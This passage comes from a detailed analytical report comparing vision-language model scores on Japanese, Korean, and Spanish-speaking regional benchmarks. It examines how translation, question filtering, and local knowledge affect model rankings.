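| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 61.1 | 62.8 | 57.4 | 54.7 |
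| Qwen3-VL 8B | 50.4 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 50.4 | 53.3 | 35.3 | 28.0 |
| Heron-NVILA-Lite 15B | 42.6 | 59.2 | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| Sarashina2.2-Vision 3B | 36.7 | 61.5 | 33.6 | 54.0 |

The spread persists. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are 1.8 points apart on the translated questions, about one standard error, and 9.5 points apart on the new ones, more than five standard errors. GPT-5.2 missed 87 of the 600 new questions and Gemini missed 30. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, except that GPT-4o scored higher than Claude on the new questions. Miyai and colleagues don't break down GPT-5.2's errors, so some of the 87 may again be refusals to name a person.

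On JMMMU-Pro, the gaps are 1.3 and 6.7 points. Nano Banana Pro belongs to the same family as Gemini 3 Pro, which might have given Gemini an advantage in reading the images, but Gemini's lead shrank on both parts.

Among smaller models, the ranking reverses between the translated and new questions. Sarashina2.2-Vision, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters from SoftBank's SB Intuitions, is 14 points behind Qwen3-VL 8B on the translated questions and 6 points ahead on the new ones. It is also 24 points behind Qwen2.5-VL 32B on the translated questions but within about a point of it on the new ones. Miyai and colleagues tried two prompts on each open model and reported the better overall result. The prompt makes a large difference here, as Qwen3-VL 8B scored 38.9% on the translated questions when asked for a direct answer, instead of 50.4%. But when both models get the same prompt, whichever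 it is, Qwen3-VL 8B is ahead on the translated questions and Sarashina on the new ones.

For the 14 models in the 2025 paper, the rank correlation between scores on the translated questions and scores on the newly written ones is about 0.6. It falls to about 0.4 without Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which are far ahead on both. The translated questions therefore separate very strong models from weak ones, but they are a poor guide to how the rest compare on the newly written questions. Some of the difference between the two rankings is noise. The correlation may also be lower because four of the remaining 12 models were built for Japanese, a larger share than in most comparisons.

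A model can also lose its advantage in local knowledge if it can't read the question. Heron-NVILA-Lite, from the Japanese company Turing, answered 59.2% of the new questions correctly when it got them as text, but 26.7%, about chance, when they were in the image. Reading is only part of the problem, though. Across the models Miyai and colleagues tested, the correlation between transcription accuracy and JMMMU-Pro score was 0.59. Sarashina2.2-Vision transcribed the questions about as well as Heron-NVILA-Lite but still scored 54.0%.

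Published scores for models released in 2026 mostly cover JMMMU as a whole. LLM-jp, a Japanese research project that builds open models, compared its LLM-jp-4-VL 9B with three other models. The last column shows scores on MECHA-ja, which has 1,818 questions on Japanese culture and everyday knowledge.

| Model | MMMU (English) | JMMMU | MECHA-ja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.1 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
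| Gemma 4 12B | 72.7 | 63.8 | 71.5 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 65.3 | 50.9 | 56.6 |
| LLM-jp-4-VL 9B | 50.4 | 47.5 | 69.7 |

On MMMU, the English exam, LLM-jp's model scores 29 points below Qwen3.5 9B, but the two are level on MECHA-ja. InternVL3.5 8B beats LLM-jp's model by 15 points on MMMU and trails it by 13 on MECHA-ja. LLM-jp has an interest in the outcome, but its model does poorly on MMMU. The gaps on JMMMU fall between those on the other two tests, as expected for a benchmark that is 55% translated.

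The total therefore hides the separate results of the two parts, and it depends heavily on the test settings. Morishige (2026), in *Compared Nemotron 3 Nano Omni / Gemma 4 / Cosmos-Reason2*, ran three models on JMMMU for the Japanese company Classmethod. They scored between 43.8% and 47.0%, with Gemma 4 26B last. The smaller Gemma 4 12B scored 63.8% in LLM-jp's test, which allowed very long reasoning. In Morishige's test, Gemma 4 26B also scored only 6.7% on energy and power, far below chance, which suggests that many of its answers were cut off or invalid. On Heron-Bench, where models answer questions about Japanese pictures in their own words, the same model did best of the three, averaging 3.6 out of 5 against 2.8 and 2.6.

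English scores now barely separate the strongest models. In Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a ranking from September, the top four models score between 89.1% and 90.6%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were almost as close on JMMMU's translated questions, so similar English scores are weak evidence that the four would also score alike on the newly written Japanese questions.

JMMMU's own Japanese questions may soon be unable to rank the strongest models reliably. Gemini 3 Pro already answers all but 30 of them correctly, and when models miss so few, a few wrong answer keys can change their order. Such errors are common in Japanese tests. For *JAMMEval*, Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) checked seven other Japanese benchmarks twice by hand and found ambiguous questions, incorrect answers and items that a model could solve without the picture. After they fixed these problems, scores varied less from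 run to run and separated strong models from weak ones better.

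## KMMMU: Korean exam questions and their English translations

JMMMU translated English exam questions into Japanese. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) instead collected questions that Koreans had written for Korean exams, translated 200 of them into English, and checked whether models still got them right.

KMMMU has 3,466 questions with pictures, none of them translated. They come from four kinds of South Korean exam: civil-service aptitude tests, 252 technical qualification exams, recruitment tests for public bodies, and academic Olympiads. Software extracted the questions from PDFs and websites, and five native speakers corrected the results against the originals. About 82% of the questions are multiple choice with one right answer, and the rest ask for several options, a number or a written answer.

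A subset of 300 questions requires knowledge of Korean laws, institutions or terminology. One shows a picture of a regulation on quarrying permits with two blanks, and the model has to fill in the steepest average slope allowed for the site (35° or 45°) and the limit for the cut rock face (1:0.4 or 1:0.5). A model that reads every character in the picture correctly can still answer wrongly, because the answer depends on the Mountainous Districts Management Act, which requires 35° and 1:0.5.

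Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify Korean-specific questions. They checked every question it marked, but only a sample of the rest, so some Korean-specific questions may remain among the other 3,166. Any that do would make the gap between the two groups look slightly too small.

### The questions four models could not answer

Lee and colleagues started with 68,214 questions and ran four models on them in turn, removing each question that a model answered correctly.

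| Filtering model | Questions it saw | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 68,214 | 18,309 | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 49,905 | 8,390 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41,515 | 18,368 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23,147 | 19,681 | 85% |

KMMMU consists of the 5% of the original questions that all four filtering models got wrong. The models got some of the other 95% right by luck. The first model removed about as many questions as random guessing would. The last accounted for most of the selection beyond chance, since it solved 85% of the questions the others had left.

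The best open-weight model on KMMMU, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B, scored 42.1%. It would almost certainly do far better on the original 68,214 questions. Filtering them makes the benchmark useful for telling strong models apart, but the score no longer shows how well a model would do on ordinary Korean exam questions.

Filtering also concentrates faulty questions, because a model that works out the right answer will not match a wrong key. If 1% of the original keys were wrong and half of those questions survived, they would make up about a tenth of KMMMU. The actual rate of wrong keys is unknown, but exam questions collected online can contain many errors. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help check KMMLU, an older text-only test collected from exam websites, and found problems such as missing information or garbled notation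 in 7.66% of its questions. Lee and colleagues' five reviewers presumably caught many such problems before filtering.

Lee and colleagues argue that the filter hardly distorted the benchmark, because a language model's numerical representations of the remaining questions resemble those of the original ones. This is good evidence that the mix of topics stayed similar, but it gives no information about difficulty or wrong answer keys.

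KMMMU's hard subset shows how much this kind of selection can affect a ranking. It contains the 627 questions that Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 nano and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 235B all missed. The Qwen model ranked first among 17 open-weight models on the full set. It ranked last on the hard subset, with 7.7%, because it had already missed those questions once. VARCO-VISION 2.0 14B, a Korean model that scored 27.6% on the full set, ranked first on the hard subset with 19.6%.

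To save money, Lee and colleagues tested the leading closed models only on this subset. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.4% and GPT-5 scored 30.6%. GPT-5 nano is a smaller version of GPT-5 and probably makes some of the same mistakes, so the selection may have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points.

### The gap on Korean-specific questions

Korean-specific questions are mostly about law, business and public administration, so models could do worse on them simply because those subjects are hard. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated a controlled gap. Within each of the nine disciplines, they subtracted a model's accuracy on the other questions from its accuracy on the Korean-specific ones, then averaged the differences, weighted by each discipline's share of the whole benchmark. The table covers nine of the eleven models for which they report this gap.

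| Model | Other questions | Korean-specific | Controlled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 40.6% | 27.1% | −13.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0% | 28.4% | −12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, reasoning | 43.2% | 30.2% | −11.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 36.6% | 26.2% | −8.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.3% | 27.4% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 30.2% | 22.0% | −6.0 |
| VARCO-VISION 2.0 14B | 27.7% | 26.1% | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 24.3% | 27.1% | +4.0 |
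| HyperCLOVAX-SEED 3B | 17.6% | 24.2% | +5.2 |

For Qwen3-VL 235B, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −19.3 to −7.4 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was positive for two small models, HyperCLOVAX-SEED 3B from the Korean company Naver and Qwen3-VL 8B, which has no particular focus on Korean.

Scores on the Korean-specific questions range only from 22.0% to 30.2%, and Qwen3-VL 8B scores the same as the 235B version. Chance level for most of these questions is 20% to 25%, so all of these models do little better than guessing. The gap between these and the other questions grows with a model's strength mostly because stronger models do better on the other questions.

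This also explains the positive gaps. Far more of the other questions ask for a number or for more than one option, which makes them hard to guess, so a weak model can score higher on the Korean-specific questions without knowing anything about Korea. Adjusting for discipline removes only part of this effect, since question formats also vary within a discipline.

According to Lee and colleagues, the gap for Qwen3-VL 235B is concentrated in two disciplines. In business and public administration, it got 23.2% of the Korean-specific questions right and 69.5% of the others. In law and ethics, the figures were 27.6% and 65.2%. In engineering, the largest discipline, the figures were almost the same.

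The −13.4-point gap understates how much worse the model does on a typical Korean-specific question because it weights disciplines by their share of the whole benchmark. Engineering makes up 35% of the benchmark but only 15% of the Korean-specific questions. Weighting disciplines by their number of Korean-specific questions instead gives a gap of about −26 points. However, law and ethics have only 22 questions that are not Korean-specific, which makes this larger figure less reliable. Those 22 may also be a different kind of question, such as a logic puzzle about a contract, which the model can answer from the information given. If so, both figures partly measure the difference between recalling a rule and reasoning from given information.

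### Models trained for Korean

Lee and colleagues conclude that specialising in Korean is not enough, because the best Korean model, VARCO-VISION, scored 27.6% on the full set, while the best open-weight model overall scored 42.1%. But VARCO-VISION has 14 billion parameters and the other model has 235 billion. VARCO-VISION did reasonably well for its size. It beat Qwen3-VL 8B (24.6%) and Google's Gemma 3 27B (23.8%), but trailed Qwen3-VL 32B (35.7%). Its 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 23.6%, against 14.2% for Qwen3-VL 2B.

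Some Japanese models on JMMMU ranked much higher on newly written Japanese questions than on translated ones. The Korean model VARCO-VISION 14B showed no such advantage on the Korean-specific questions. It scored 26.1%, a point below Qwen3-VL 8B. With 300 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

The subject matter may partly explain the difference. JMMMU's new questions are about castles, paintings and historical events, which many web pages describe, while KMMMU's are often about the exact wording of a regulation. The filter may also contribute, because it removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer, probably including those about better-known facts about Korea.

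### The same 200 questions in Korean and English

To test whether the difficulty comes from the Korean language or from local knowledge, Lee and colleagues translated the text and answer options of 200 Korean-specific questions into English, keeping the pictures, correct answers and question types the same. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.5% in Korean to 29.0% in English, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 58.0% to 40.0%.

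These are paired items, so each question has one of four outcomes for each model.

| Outcome | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 52 | 78 |
| Right only in Korean | 33 | 38 |
| Right only in English | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong in both languages | 109 | 82 |

GPT-5 answered 52 + 33 = 85 questions correctly in Korean and 52 + 6 = 58 in English. The 52 questions it got right in both languages and the 109 it got wrong in both don't affect the difference between the scores. The drop comes entirely from the discordant pairs, the questions it got right in only one language, and equals (33 − 6)/200, or 13.5 points. For Gemini, the drop is (38 − 2)/200, or 18 points.

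McNemar's test uses only these discordant pairs. If the language made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour Korean or English, like a coin toss. Gemini has 40 discordant pairs, and only two favour English. Of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 40 tosses, 821 have two heads or fewer. Doubling that share to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a probability of about 1.5 in a billion. For GPT-5, where six of 39 discordant pairs favour English, the probability is about 1.4 in 100,000.

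A model's answers vary somewhat between runs, so a few would change even if it saw the same Korean text twice. But those changes should go in both directions about equally often, and the observed changes go overwhelmingly in one. The size of the drop is less certain than its existence, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 19 points for GPT-5 and 12 to 24 for Gemini.

### Is it knowledge or language?

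Lee and colleagues summarise the result as "The deficit is localized knowledge, not Korean-language processing." They reason that models generally handle English at least as well as Korean, so if Korean text were the obstacle, the English version should have been easier, but it was harder. This is good evidence that the Korean text isn't what makes these questions difficult for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

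GPT-5 answered 33 questions correctly in Korean but wrongly in English. Apart from a few lucky guesses, it must have had the knowledge for those questions and failed to use it when the wording changed. So the difficulty isn't necessarily due to missing knowledge, although Lee and colleagues write that it reflects local knowledge that current models have not yet encoded.

A likely reason is that translation removes the terms that help a model recall what it has learned. A model that learned the quarrying rules from Korean web pages will have learned them together with the Korean name of the act. Given the English name, it first has to work out which Korean law is meant, because a translated term may fit several rules where the official Korean term identifies one. The drop shows that language matters for these questions, although in the opposite way from the one that Lee and colleagues ruled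 out. In their appendix, Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that translation may disrupt local terminology and its connection to the Korean text in the picture.

A second possible cause is that the English questions came with Korean pictures, so a model had to connect English terms with Korean labels. Translating the pictures made little difference on JMMMU, but wording matters more in a regulation with gaps in it than in a table of numbers. Translation errors could also have lowered the English scores.

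The most useful comparison to add would be a set of ordinary questions translated in the same way. If GPT-5 also lost 13 points on translated physics questions from Korean exams, the drop would come from translation in general. If it lost nothing, local terms would be the likely cause. The JMMMU results are a hint that translation itself matters, because all 19 models did better on the English originals than on the Japanese translations. In both benchmarks, models did better in the questions' original language, as one would expect if translation usually loses something.

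Another weakness is that the controlled gaps are for open-weight models such as Qwen3-VL, whereas the translation experiment used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Lee and colleagues don't report how those two models' scores on Korean-specific questions compare with their scores on other questions, so they are trying to explain a deficit that they have measured only in other models. Gemini 3 Flash's 58.0% in Korean suggests that it has far more knowledge of Korean institutions than the open-weight models do.

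Lee and colleagues acknowledge that language, difficulty, visual complexity and local knowledge often occur together, and that their analyses don't fully separate these factors.

Supplying the knowledge would be a more direct test. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, did this with text-only Korean exam questions. For each question, they listed the rules and facts needed to answer it, then had a model write new questions that require the same knowledge but make it harder to apply, for example by asking which of two competing rules covers a case. After automatic and human checks, 287 of 1,964 generated questions remained. Eight models answered them with and without being given the necessary knowledge.

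The models still misapplied the knowledge when it was given to them. Among the errors of three Korean models, the share due to misapplied knowledge rose from 37.3% to 76.9% as the questions demanded more application. These shares don't carry over directly to KMMMU, because Kim and colleagues used questions without pictures and selected them for difficulty. But they show that a wrong answer to a question about Korean law doesn't necessarily mean the model hasn't learned the law. The 109 KMMMU questions that GPT-5 missed in both languages could include failures of both knowledge and application.

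### A small vehicle and a passenger vehicle

Lee and colleagues give an example in which the model could read the picture but chose the wrong answer. The question requires finding the standard for a small vehicle in a table. Korean regulations define a small vehicle by its engine displacement (1,000 to 1,600 cc) and a passenger vehicle by its number of seats (up to 15).

Qwen3-VL 235B read the table correctly, but it then had to identify which legal category the question referred to. In its reasoning, it used the same English expression for both Korean terms, and after that nothing distinguished the two categories. It chose the wrong one and applied that category's standard.

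A five-seat car with a 1,400 cc engine meets both definitions, while a 12-seat van with a 2,500 cc engine is a passenger vehicle but not a small one. Someone who doesn't know the definitions and thinks of both categories as ordinary cars can only guess which row to use.

Lee and colleagues classify this as a failure to recall institutional knowledge and match categories. It could equally be a failure of language, because the model lost the distinction when it moved from Korean to English. They cite earlier research in which multilingual models often translated a question into a preferred language while reasoning, and did worse as a result. Asking Qwen3-VL to define each Korean term separately, without a picture, would help distinguish these explanations. If it defined both correctly, it would have the knowledge but lose the distinction while working out its answer.

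The example also suggests how translating a question can make it harder for every model. If the translator calls both categories "passenger car", the translated question no longer contains the information that identifies the right row. The translator could keep the categories distinct by adding their definitions, but that would give away part of what the question tests.

### Translated and local exams in medicine and law

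KMMMU has no translated counterpart on the same subjects, but text-only exams do. Hong and colleagues built KMMLU-Pro from 2,822 questions in the latest exams for 14 Korean professional licences. They compared four models' scores on KMMLU-Pro and on the Korean version of MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of a widely used English exam benchmark. The scores were close in medicine but far apart in law, because the translated law questions mostly follow American law.

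The translated and local exams contain different questions, so the local law exams could simply be harder. But if Korean licensing exams were harder in general, or if models had memorised the answers to the well-known English benchmark, medicine should also show a large gap. It doesn't, which makes difficulty less likely to be the whole explanation. However, scores above 90% on the medical exams leave little room for a gap to appear.

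The scores on individual licences, in per cent, show the gap between the two fields. A judicial scrivener prepares court documents and property registrations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

| Model | Physician | Pharmacist | Lawyer | Judicial scrivener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 92.7 | 93.4 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 96.7 | 94.1 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
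| OpenAI o3 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 41.3 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 38.0 | 45.5 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, reasoning | 87.3 | 88.6 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 88.7 | 87.1 | 34.7 | 33.3 |

The choice of subject can change which model looks better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 are within two points of each other on the physician and pharmacist exams. Across the four law licence exams, which also include those for labour and patent attorneys, Claude got about 65% of 696 questions right and o3 about 55%, a difference of more than three standard errors. A developer choosing a model for Korean legal software would not have seen this difference in a translated medical test.

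The same data provide a fairer test of Korean training than KMMMU does. EXAONE 4.0 comes from LG AI Research, where most of the KMMLU-Pro team works, and the version in the table has the same number of parameters as Qwen3 32B. The two models score about the same on the physician and pharmacist exams, but EXAONE leads by about eight points across the four law licences. It also leads by ten points on the accountancy exam, which involves a lot of calculation, so its advantage may not come entirely from knowing Korean law.

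Local knowledge can also decide whether a model passes an exam in a field that is mostly the same everywhere. Korea's pharmacist exam includes a section on law, and candidates must score at least 40% in every subject to pass. The models o3-mini, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick all scored above 85% on the exam but failed because of the law section.

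## One language, several countries: English, Spanish and Korean

KMMMU includes questions about South Korean law, such as those on quarrying permits and vehicle classes. North Koreans speak the same language but live under different laws, so a good KMMMU score is weak evidence that a model would help them. The problem is larger for Spanish, because an English test translated into Spanish produces a single score for 21 countries, counting Puerto Rico. Models often gave Taiwanese users mainland Chinese words, so communities that share a language can get noticeably different results. Measuring such differences requires separate questions about each country.

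### The same everyday questions about sixteen regions

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve vision-language models on everyday life in 16 regions. Three pairs of regions share a language: the United States and the United Kingdom, Spain and Mexico, and South and North Korea. The questions come from BLEnD, an older text-only collection in which people described the food, sport, family life, schools, work and holidays of their own region. Tan and colleagues kept 313 question templates whose answers a picture can show.

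Each fact appears in three multiple-choice formats, each with four options. The first names the region and asks for the item, for example which snack is common among preschool children in West Java, Indonesia (jelly). The second names jelly and asks for the region. The third replaces the word "jelly" with a generated picture and asks where "this snack" is common. The table shows the twelve models' average accuracy in per cent.

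| Region | Region given, choose the thing | Thing named, choose the region | Picture shown, choose the region | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 74.4 |
| United Kingdom | 66.0 | 70.0 | 81.2 | 72.4 |
| Mexico | 59.1 | 55.0 | 77.1 | 63.7 |
| Spain | 58.2 | 55.2 | 72.9 | 62.1 |
| South Korea | 58.6 | 67.0 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
| North Korea | 49.5 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 46.8 |

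All the prompts, including the answer options, are in English, so weak Korean can't explain the gap between the two Koreas, and weak Spanish can't explain the gaps between Spanish-speaking countries. But the test also leaves out the language people in these countries would use. A model could correctly identify what Mexican children eat and still, in Spanish, call it by the word used in Madrid.

Each region has about 300 facts, many of them used in several questions with different wrong options. One model's score for a region therefore has a standard error of nearly three points, and the standard error of the difference between two regions is about four. The gaps of 2.0 points between the United States and Britain and 1.7 between Mexico and Spain are too small to distinguish from chance. The 21-point gap between North and South Korea is about five standard errors.

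The Korean gap varies by format, though, from 9 points when the question names the region to 23 with a picture and 32 when the question names the thing. The American lead over Britain comes entirely from questions that name the thing, and Britain is slightly ahead in the other two formats.

A likely reason is that models choose a well-known country when they are unsure. In one question, the answer key gives Britain as the place where skiing is the most popular winter sport, but Qwen2.5-VL 32B chose the United States in both the text and picture versions. This habit raises the American score without any knowledge of American life, and it lowers North Korea's. Models gave the same wrong answer in both formats on 8.1% of the North Korean questions and 2.5% of the South Korean ones. When the question names the region, the options are snacks or sports instead of countries, so the habit doesn't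 apply. The 9-point gap is therefore the better estimate of how much weaker the models' knowledge of North Korea is.

### Pictures that may show the answer

Across all regions, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 69.8% when the question included a picture of the item instead of its name. This is odd, because a picture of jelly normally gives a model no more information about where children eat it than the word does. Tan and colleagues suggest that the pictures contain extra cultural cues. They probably do, because the prompt for Google's image generator asked for a photo of the item in the country concerned, and that country is the correct answer.

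One question asks where chess is the most popular sport played without a ball. Qwen2.5-VL 32B chose North Korea when given the word "chess" and Greece, the correct answer, when given the picture. Chess looks the same everywhere, so if this wasn't luck, something else in the picture must have suggested Greece. The picture format partly tests whether a model can guess where a scene is set, which is different from knowing what people there do.

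Tan and colleagues had three annotators check a sample of 500 generated images. The annotators rejected 27 by majority vote, including a generic landscape that was supposed to show Qabala in Azerbaijan. Three models then answered questions about 100 facts, once with generated images and once with photographs that annotators had found online. The average score was 74.7% with the generated images and 76.3% with the photographs. Images from an older generator gave only 55.0%, so the score depends heavily on the generator.

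This comparison supports using generated pictures for the overall average, but it supports comparing regions much less, because 100 facts spread over 16 regions leave about six for each. An image generator may well draw South Korean food better than North Korean food, and six facts are too few to detect the difference. Tan and colleagues warn that the images may contain stereotypes or show generic versions of local things.

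### Photographs from seven Spanish-speaking countries

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) uses local pictures and local question writers. Contributors from 30 countries took photographs or chose openly licensed ones, then wrote 10,374 four-option questions about them. They wrote each question in the local language and translated it into English, so every question has a paired version. The Spanish questions come from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Spain and Uruguay.

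On the whole test, the language of the question made little difference on average for the two strong models of 2024. GPT-4o scored 75.4% in English and 74.3% in the local languages, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 66.9% and 68.5%. The small open model LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 49.6% in English to 35.5% in the local languages. Romero and colleagues say the gap tends to be smaller for well-studied languages such as Spanish. On the Brazilian questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 60.7% in English and 51.2% in Portuguese, a smaller drop than on the whole test.

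The seven Spanish-speaking countries are harder to compare with each other because each has few questions, from 234 for Chile to 362 for Ecuador (Zhao, Choenni et al., 2025, *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*). A model that gets 58% right has a standard error of 2.6 to 3.2 points on sets of that size, so its scores for two countries need to differ by about eight points before the gap is clearly more than chance.

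If a model were equally good on all seven Spanish-speaking countries in CVQA, chance alone would put its highest and lowest scores about eight points apart on average. The true uncertainty is larger, because each photograph has about two questions, and a model that doesn't recognise a building will probably get both wrong. A ranking of these countries by score would therefore be mostly noise unless the gaps were well above ten points.

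Zhao and colleagues also tested three 7-billion-parameter models on the English versions of the questions. They split each country's questions into two halves, which the table combines. Scores are in per cent.

| Origin of the questions | Number | Qwen2.5-VL | Pangea | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 311 | 72.3 | 57.6 | 50.2 |
| Singapore (Chinese) | 212 | 72.6 | 57.1 | 54.7 |
| Seven Spanish-speaking countries | 2,058 | 57.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 |
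| Brazil | 284 | 69.4 | 60.2 | 54.2 |

China and Singapore share a language, and their scores differ by less than a point for two models and by 4.5 points, about one standard error, for the third. A Chinese-language test from either country would have led to the same view of these three models. But the two sets use different facts and photographs, so easier questions in one could be offsetting the models' weaker knowledge of that country.

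Zhao and colleagues mainly tested whether models have internal units that respond mostly to one culture. They recorded which units were active on each country's questions, switched off the 1% that seemed most specific to that country, and tested the model again. On average across 25 cultural groups, this changed 12.6% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers about that country and 4.3% of its answers about other countries.

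Among the seven Spanish-speaking countries, switching off one country's units changed roughly 7.5% to 12% of the answers about another. This is far above the usual spillover, even though every question was in English. The model apparently treats these countries as related, so a test from one of them might be more informative about the others. The evidence for separate national knowledge is thin. Switching off the matching units lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on the Mexican questions and 5.1 points on the Chilean ones, or just 11 and 6 questions.

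CVQA can't be used to compare varieties of Arabic or Portuguese, because its only Arabic set is Egyptian and its only Portuguese set is Brazilian. Its only questions from English-speaking countries are in Irish, from Ireland, and in Chinese, from Singapore.

### Spain and Latin America in text-only tests

Text-only tests have far more questions, and most favour Spain. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) built one, LatamQA, in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*. They collected Wikipedia articles on the culture of 20 Latin American countries, had a sociologist remove irrelevant categories, and used a language model to write 23,499 multiple-choice questions from the remaining articles. One is about the role of the *machi*, a healer, in Mapuche culture. They made another set about Spain in a similar way and machine-translated all the questions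 into English.

All nine models with results did better on Spain. The table shows scores for five of them, in per cent, with Brazil left out of the Latin American columns.

| Model | Latin America, in Spanish | Spain, in Spanish | Latin America, in English | Spain, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-large | 85.4 | 87.6 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| PatagonIA | 82.0 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.5 | 88.0 | 78.2 | 85.1 |
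| Qwen3 430B | 75.8 | 83.7 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 76.1 |

The gap in Spanish ranges from 2.2 to 10.3 points across the nine models. It also appears in English, at 4.6 to 16.0 points, so a preference for European Spanish can't fully explain it. The models seem to have learned more of the facts about Spain that this test covers. PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, also has the gap, at 4.9 points.

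Karmim and colleagues note that models also did better on Spain than on Mexico in the original BLEnD. In BLEnD-Vis, which draws on the same questions, Mexico is level with Spain or slightly ahead. For BLEnD-Vis, Tan and colleagues kept only things that a picture can show and asked about them only in English. Either choice could have removed Spain's lead. The lead therefore varies between benchmarks, and a test developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

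Two other studies tested knowledge of regional language rather than facts. Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* ("it's the same but not the same"), gave nine models 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. Models had to answer as a native speaker of one of seven varieties of Spanish. These varieties can use different words for the same thing. For example, "to stand up" is *levantarse* in Spain and *pararse* in most of Latin America. All nine models did best on the Spanish of Spain. GPT-4o got 29 of 30 right for Spain, 24 for Chile, 22 for the Caribbean mainland, and 21 each for the Andes, the Caribbean islands, and Mexico with Central America.

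Some of Spain's lead probably comes from the test's design. Many questions contrast a widespread form with a regional one, and Spain often uses the widespread one. A model that ignored its instructions and always picked the most common form would score well when told to answer as a Spaniard and badly when told to answer as a Mexican or a Peruvian. The exceptions fit this explanation. Eight of the nine models missed the question where the expected answer for Spain was *este agua*, a common form that grammar books reject in favour of *esta agua*.

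*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) used a much larger set of words. Linguists had recorded which words people in each country mainly use for 934 things. The list has six words for a car, of which Spain mainly uses *coche*, while Argentina uses *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. In one format, the model had to select all the words that someone from a given country would use.

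Kawasaki scored these answers by the overlap *J* between the correct words and the words the model selected, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. A model that selects *coche* and *auto* for Spain gets *J* = 1/2. Random selection also produces some overlap, so the final score is (*J* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), where *E* is the overlap expected by chance. In this example, with one correct word and two selected from a list of six, *E* is about 0.125 and the score is 0.43. A perfect answer scores 1 and a chance-level answer scores 0.

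Nine of the ten models scored highest on Spain, which averaged 0.38, ahead of Argentina at 0.33. Every model scored lowest on Chile, between 0.13 and 0.15. In a second format, where models answered yes or no about one word at a time, eight of the ten again scored highest on Spain.

### Web text, difficulty and authorship

The usual explanation for such gaps is the amount of text each country puts on the web. In the web text Kawasaki used as a stand-in for training data, Spain has 48.8 billion tokens, more than the other 20 countries together. Argentina has 12.8 billion, Mexico 10.8 billion and Equatorial Guinea 20 million. This fits Spain's lead but doesn't explain the other countries' positions very well. Chile has the fourth-largest amount but came last in the word-selection format, while Equatorial Guinea has the least and came third.

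Kawasaki therefore added a second factor, how much a country's vocabulary differs from Spain's. Equatorial Guinea's vocabulary is among the closest, so a model that answers with words from Spain will often be right there. In an exploratory regression, the selection scores were generally more closely associated with this difference than with the amount of text, while the reverse held for the yes-or-no questions. With only 21 countries, a few unusual ones can change this result.

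Difference from Spain can't explain the low scores on Chile either. Colombia and Costa Rica differ more from Spain than Chile does, yet GPT-4o scored 0.30 and 0.33 on them and 0.15 on Chile. Stronger models scored up to twice as high as weaker ones on Spain, but almost no higher on Chile. On the yes-or-no questions for Chile, GPT-4o did worse than random answers would, and much smaller models did better. This pattern would be expected if the linguists' labels for Chile differed from those for other countries, for instance in how common a word had to be to count. GPT-4o did well on Chile in a test by Mayor-Rocher and colleagues, missing only one of ten vocabulary questions. Kawasaki acknowledges that the labels may have contributed to differences between countries, but doesn't single out Chile.

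Question difficulty is a bigger problem in CVQA because its questions differ from country to country. Romero and colleagues warn that comparisons between countries may be unfair, since some teams mostly asked what an object is while others asked for deeper knowledge. Their guidelines contain examples of both. One shows the Aztec sun stone, which is famous far outside Mexico, and another asks for the name of a statue of the Virgin in Quito. A model could miss the second question and still know as much about ordinary life in Ecuador as in Mexico.

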